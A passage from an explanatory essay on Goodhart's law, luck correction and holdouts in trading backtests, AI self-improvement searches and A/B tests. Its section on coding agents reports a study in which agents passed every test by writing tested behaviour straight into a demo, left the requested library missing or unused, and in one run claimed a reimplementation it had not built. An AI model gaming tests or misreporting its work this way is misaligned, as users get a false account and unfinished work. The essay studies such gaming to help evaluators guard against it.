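Counting trials and estimating the spread are enough to correct for luck, but a candidate that passes this correction can still have any of the other three faults. For example, the leaky strategy in *What survives honest evaluation?* passed the tests for luck with a Sharpe ratio of 35.

### The four kinds of Goodhart's law

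Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which choosing by a measure can break its link with the goal:

- Regressional Goodhart: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high measure also selects for noise. The best of 200 backtests is an example.
- Extremal Goodhart: very high values of the measure occur in conditions unlike those where people observed the link. A backtest might assume that the agent can always trade at the quoted price, which is nearly true for large companies. A search for the highest score could lead the agent to trade tiny companies many times a day, where the assumption is badly wrong.
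- Causal Goodhart: acting on the measure or its causes changes the link. In one of the paper's examples, someone uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, but builds so many that they change the wind. Similarly, a trader's own large orders can move prices.
- Adversarial Goodhart: someone with different goals exploits the measure. A person who sells strategies and knows that buyers want a ratio above 1.5 can keep searching until one passes.

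The deflated Sharpe ratio addresses only regressional Goodhart, because it corrects only for luck. If the agent's trades would move prices, the backtest is wrong for a different reason, and the size of that error can't be calculated from the number of trials. Deflation could help against the dishonest seller if the buyer knew how many strategies the seller had tried, but the seller has an incentive to hide that number.

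Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat and advises "just use Bayes". These statements are compatible because a winner's score will still tend to exceed its value, but shrinkage can predict the average excess. The prediction depends on the distribution of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A correction that assumes normal noise would then be much too small.

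### A large hidden test set

Suppose the user wants an image classifier and will judge it on 10,000 examples that the agent can't see. A program can log every submission, and the luck in each score is easy to estimate. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The top scorer among 100 equally good models would score about 0.76 points above its true accuracy on average, or less if the models make similar mistakes.

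This calculation assumes that the agent chose its 100 models without learning from the test set. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the trial count to agents that do learn from it. Its method, REUSE, is for an agent that repeatedly proposes changes to an AI system. In each round, a program compares the changed versions with the current one on the same test set, and the agent learns only which version, if any, will replace the current one.

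For each comparison, the program looks at the examples that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If the candidate is no better than the current system, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each of these, which gives a p-value. The candidate needs a p-value below a share of this error budget:

δ = α / ( t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) )

Here α is the acceptable chance of even one false improvement in the whole search, t is the round, p is the number of replacements so far and K is the number of candidates per round. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds had replacements. Multiplying it by K^p gives the number of histories that could have led to this point, and the extra factor of K accounts for the choice among candidates in the current round.

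The budget shrinks extremely fast. If α is 5% and K is 8, it is 0.0016 in the first round and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the hundredth after three replacements. But the improvement that the method can reliably detect depends on the logarithm of the budget:

smallest detectable improvement ≈ √( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n )

where d is the share of examples on which the two systems differ and n is the size of the test set. With 10,000 examples and d = 5%, the smallest detectable improvement rises only from 0.8 percentage points to 1.9.

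Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a dataset for classifying forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a machine-learning program. The researchers ran 30 searches with 2,000 test examples and 30 with 10,000, then checked every replacement on 50,000 other examples. REUSE made no false replacements, while up to 20.7% of the replacements made by competing methods were not real improvements. REUSE's final systems were about as good as those from the best competing methods (within 0.04 percentage points), so its main benefit was knowing which changes had helped.

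Sun and colleagues say that Bertran and colleagues' guarantees, like some others, don't cover all the sources of false improvement. This gives the earlier work too little credit, because its bound already counts the possible histories of answers. REUSE also accounts for the choice among several candidates in each round and adds a guarantee about every replacement.

Both guarantees cover only new examples drawn from the same source as the test set. A classifier tested on professional photographs might do much worse on pictures from users' phones, even if the agent submitted only one model.

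### Code that passes the given tests

A coding agent can get a perfect score that isn't due to luck and still fail to deliver what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study from June, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table built with React, a tool for making web pages. The agents had to rebuild it in Angular, a rival tool, as a library of parts that other developers could reuse. The agents ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line program with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

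The researchers had 222 automated tests of behaviour such as sorting, selection and resizing. The tests ran on a demo application because a library's behaviour is visible only when an application uses it. In some runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In others, it could run them and see which failed, but it couldn't read their code. Half of the prompts that offered the tests described them as "a development aid, *not as the goal*", and the other half left this out and gave less guidance on how to work. The task description was identical in all 18 runs and asked for reusable building blocks rather than "monolithic demos".

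| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Runs in which part of the library was missing or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
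| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

The last column comes from inspecting four parts of each library. In seven of the 12 runs with access, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo, and the matching part of the library was missing or unused. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent reported that it had finished the reimplementation, but it had put all the code in a single 1,758-line file and built no library. In the GPT-5.5 run that scored 161, the agent never used the tests and delivered a real but incomplete library.

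Ma and colleagues confirmed the inspection's findings by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run with a perfect score, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. The same change to a library that Claude's demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Correcting for luck would not have caught this. The tests were accurate, and the score would have been just as misleading if an agent had reached it on its first attempt. Sealed extra tests would also have missed the problem if they ran on the demo. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is closest to causal Goodhart. A demo normally works because the library behind it works, but the agents made the demo work directly, so a working demo no longer showed that the library worked.

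The tests were still useful. Every library built without them lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours, while Claude built a working library with a perfect score in four of its six runs with access. The study covers one task with three runs per condition, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Other coding failures are more like overfitting. Ma and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which 29.6% of plausible repairs behaved differently from the correct one. An agent that makes more attempts has more chances to find a wrong repair that happens to pass. Counting attempts and adding new tests should therefore help.

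### A business metric

A company might ask an agent to raise its sales by proposing changes to its website and running an A/B test of each one. Some changes can pass the test by luck. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* examined 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimated that 18% to 25% of the effects significant at the 5% level were false, as were 28% to 37% of those significant at the 10% level. It also estimated that about 70% of all the effects tested were truly zero.

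*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) gives the usual formula for the share of significant results that are false:

false share ≈ (1 − r) × α / ( (1 − r) × α + r × power )

where r is the share of changes that have a real effect, α is the significance level and power is the chance of detecting a real effect. If r is 30%, α is 5% and power is 85%, the false share is 12%. By this formula, the measured 18% to 25% would mean that tests detected only about a third to a half of the real effects. The study itself blames mainly the large number of changes that did nothing.

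A company therefore can't work out from its significance threshold what share of its significant improvements are false unless it also knows how often its ideas work. Kohavi (2022), a former Microsoft and Airbnb executive, puts this share at 5.9% at Microsoft, where a third of ideas succeed, and 22% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, where about a tenth do. These figures match the formula, assuming 80% power and a 2.5% chance that a useless change looks significantly better.

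People who run these tests also stop when they like the result, much as an agent stops when it reaches its target. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. This raised the share of false discoveries in the affected experiments from 33% to 40%. A ledger with one entry per experiment would miss this problem, because experimenters could stop each time they looked at the results.

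Companies have an advantage over the trading user because they can estimate the prior from a long record of similar experiments. Mudd and colleagues compared the original estimates from 167 experiments at Meta with the results when the company repeated them on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and their own method reduced it by 21%. Luck also affected the repeated results, so even perfect estimates would have shown some error.

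Meta's method shrinks large effects less because a few changes at Meta do have unusually large effects. In the shrinkage formula from earlier, it replaces τ², the variance of true quality, with (score² + τ²)/4 when the average quality is zero. This would be a poor choice for the trading example. If true Sharpe ratios follow the normal distribution assumed there, the best estimate for a strategy that scored 1.24 is about 0.2, but Meta's formula would give 0.82. Shrinkage carries over to other fields, but each field needs its own distribution of true effects.

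Using past experiments to choose the metric brings in more luck. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compares rules for deciding which changes Netflix should launch. The obvious method is to apply each rule to old tests and add up the measured gains from the changes it would have launched. This overstates the gain from a rule based on the short-term metric, because luck that raises that metric in a test often raises the long-term one as well. With the settings in the paper's simulation, the bias doubles the apparent gain even though each version has a million users. Adding more old tests doesn't remove the bias, because each test has the same one.

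Chou and colleagues instead split the users in each of 123 old Netflix tests, choosing the winner with one part and measuring its gain on the other. One rule for choosing winners required a significant gain in a new metric, and another accepted a significant gain in either the old metric or the new one. The second rule had looked far better before the split, but the two were about equal after it. Netflix adopted a new rule with an estimated improvement of 33% over the old one (p-values between 0.07 and 0.09).

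Splitting the users removes the luck in choosing each test's winner, but some luck remains in choosing among rules. Chou and colleagues say they tried several other rules and left them out for brevity, so the 33% may include some selection bias from the choice of rule.

They also give an example of causal Goodhart. Highly engaged users may be more likely to keep their subscriptions, but adding clickbait doesn't make people stay. A company can discover this by checking whether changes that raised clicks in past randomized tests also raised retention.

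### Which tools transfer?

Counting trials carries over to agents that learn from their results, but the count has to include what the agent might have tried if it had received different answers, as REUSE does. The test of REUSE on forest data is direct evidence from outside finance. For A/B tests, the count also has to include repeated looks at the data and every metric the company checked. Counting trials would not have exposed the missing libraries, and only an analogy supports the claim that it helps with code that is correct by accident.

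A deflated threshold needs a new formula, because the standard error of a Sharpe ratio doesn't apply to accuracy or sales. The image classifier calculation above shows how to adapt it, but only by analogy. Researchers have tested shrinkage on real A/B tests, and it suits a company with many past experiments better than a trader who has to guess the prior. But no correction is best for every purpose. In simulations in *Valuing Winners*, the uncorrected estimate worked best when options differed greatly, while methods that split the data worked best when the options were similar. Correcting the estimate can also make it so imprecise that a company can't tell whether a new version beats the current one.

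The choice of error rate doesn't automatically carry over either. Harvey and Liu recommended controlling the false discovery rate because an asset manager can spread the harm from false discoveries over many strategies. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) argues against controlling that rate in website tests. When about 70% of changes do nothing, the additional discoveries from a more lenient method are more likely to be false, and there may be no portfolio to spread the harm across.

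Sealed holdouts carry over unchanged to large test sets, which contain far more information than a year of prices. The machine-learning experiments described earlier tested holdouts directly on such sets. For A/B tests, a company can hold back some of its users or test the winner again on new ones. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* recommends a related design, with several versions tested in two stages. For code, sealed tests can catch a program fitted to the visible tests, but only if they check what the user wants. Ma and colleagues found the missing libraries by inspecting the code rather than with sealed tests.

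Pre-registration transfers unchanged to a single planned experiment. In the immigration data described earlier, a regression named in advance needed no correction. An agent that develops a model can't name the final model in advance, but the user can set the metric, the number of trials and the stopping rule beforehand. For code, the user can write down the requirements, but this is not enough on its own. Ma and colleagues' agents were told in writing to build reusable parts but often didn't, because the tests didn't check for them.

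Waiting for new data carries over to all three goals, and often takes less time than in trading. Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2025) organize new tests of website changes that are supposed to work well. According to Kohavi's *A/B Testing Replication Crisis*, the effects were surprisingly small in ten such tests of four changes. For code, a developer who tried to install the library would soon find that it didn't exist. The code example is only an argument, but it shows why new data can reveal problems that corrections for luck miss, provided someone measures the right outcome.

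### A better goal for the trading agent

The user in the running example asked for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio above 1.5 on the last five years of data. Suppose the user has tried 45 rules, all on the first four of those years. A better request would be:

> Find me a strategy for trading US shares that will have the highest Sharpe ratio, after costs, over the three years after I invest. Use only the first four years of prices. A separate program holds the fifth year, which neither of us has examined, and will test one strategy on it once. That program must also run and record every backtest, including failures and anything other agents try. My own 45 rules are already in the record. Estimate the strategy's future Sharpe ratio, allowing for luck and for all the trials, and explain your assumptions before the program runs the fifth-year test. Recommend the strategy only if the final estimate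 is above 0.5, which is roughly what I would expect from a share index fund. Otherwise, tell me you found nothing good enough and send me the record. I will accept that as a complete answer.

With this wording, the goal is the future return the user wants, and past performance is evidence about it. The goal no longer rewards the agent for searching until something passes 1.5. REUSE has a similar option to keep the current system when no candidate is convincing, and it still produced good systems.

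Including every trial in the record can change the result considerably. *Track or Follow?* (2026), a study of trading agents, reports a deflated Sharpe ratio of 41% based on all 73 registered trials, and 66% based on only the two main candidates.

The sealed year has to begin after the language model's training cutoff, so that the model can't have been trained on it. If the user has already studied all five years, only future returns or a market the user has never examined can serve as the holdout.

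The new wording can't guarantee a good strategy, and the agent may nearly always report that it found nothing. A Sharpe ratio measured over four years of prices has a standard error of 0.5. If the candidates' true ratios average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier examples, a strategy needs a measured ratio of 3.6 before its estimated true ratio reaches 0.5. The best of 100 candidates would have a measured ratio of about 1.36 and an estimated true ratio of 0.19. Even a ratio of 1.5 in the sealed year would raise that estimate only to 0.23.

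The answer also depends heavily on the assumed spread of the true ratios. If their standard deviation is instead 0.43, as one group's estimates for published predictors implied, a score of 1.2 is enough. The best of 100 would then have an estimated true ratio of about 0.7, and the agent would probably recommend it. With 100 correlated scores from four years, the user could hardly tell which assumption was right. If the agent has to state its assumptions before it opens the sealed year, it can't adjust them to fit that year's result, but they could still be wrong.

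The wording also doesn't protect the user if the market changes, or if the strategy carries a risk that the Sharpe ratio misses, such as a rare but ruinous loss. Three years of real returns would be a poor test of whether the agent had done well. Over that time, a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 has about a 19% chance of doing worse than the risk-free rate, and one with a true ratio of zero has about the same chance of scoring above 0.5.
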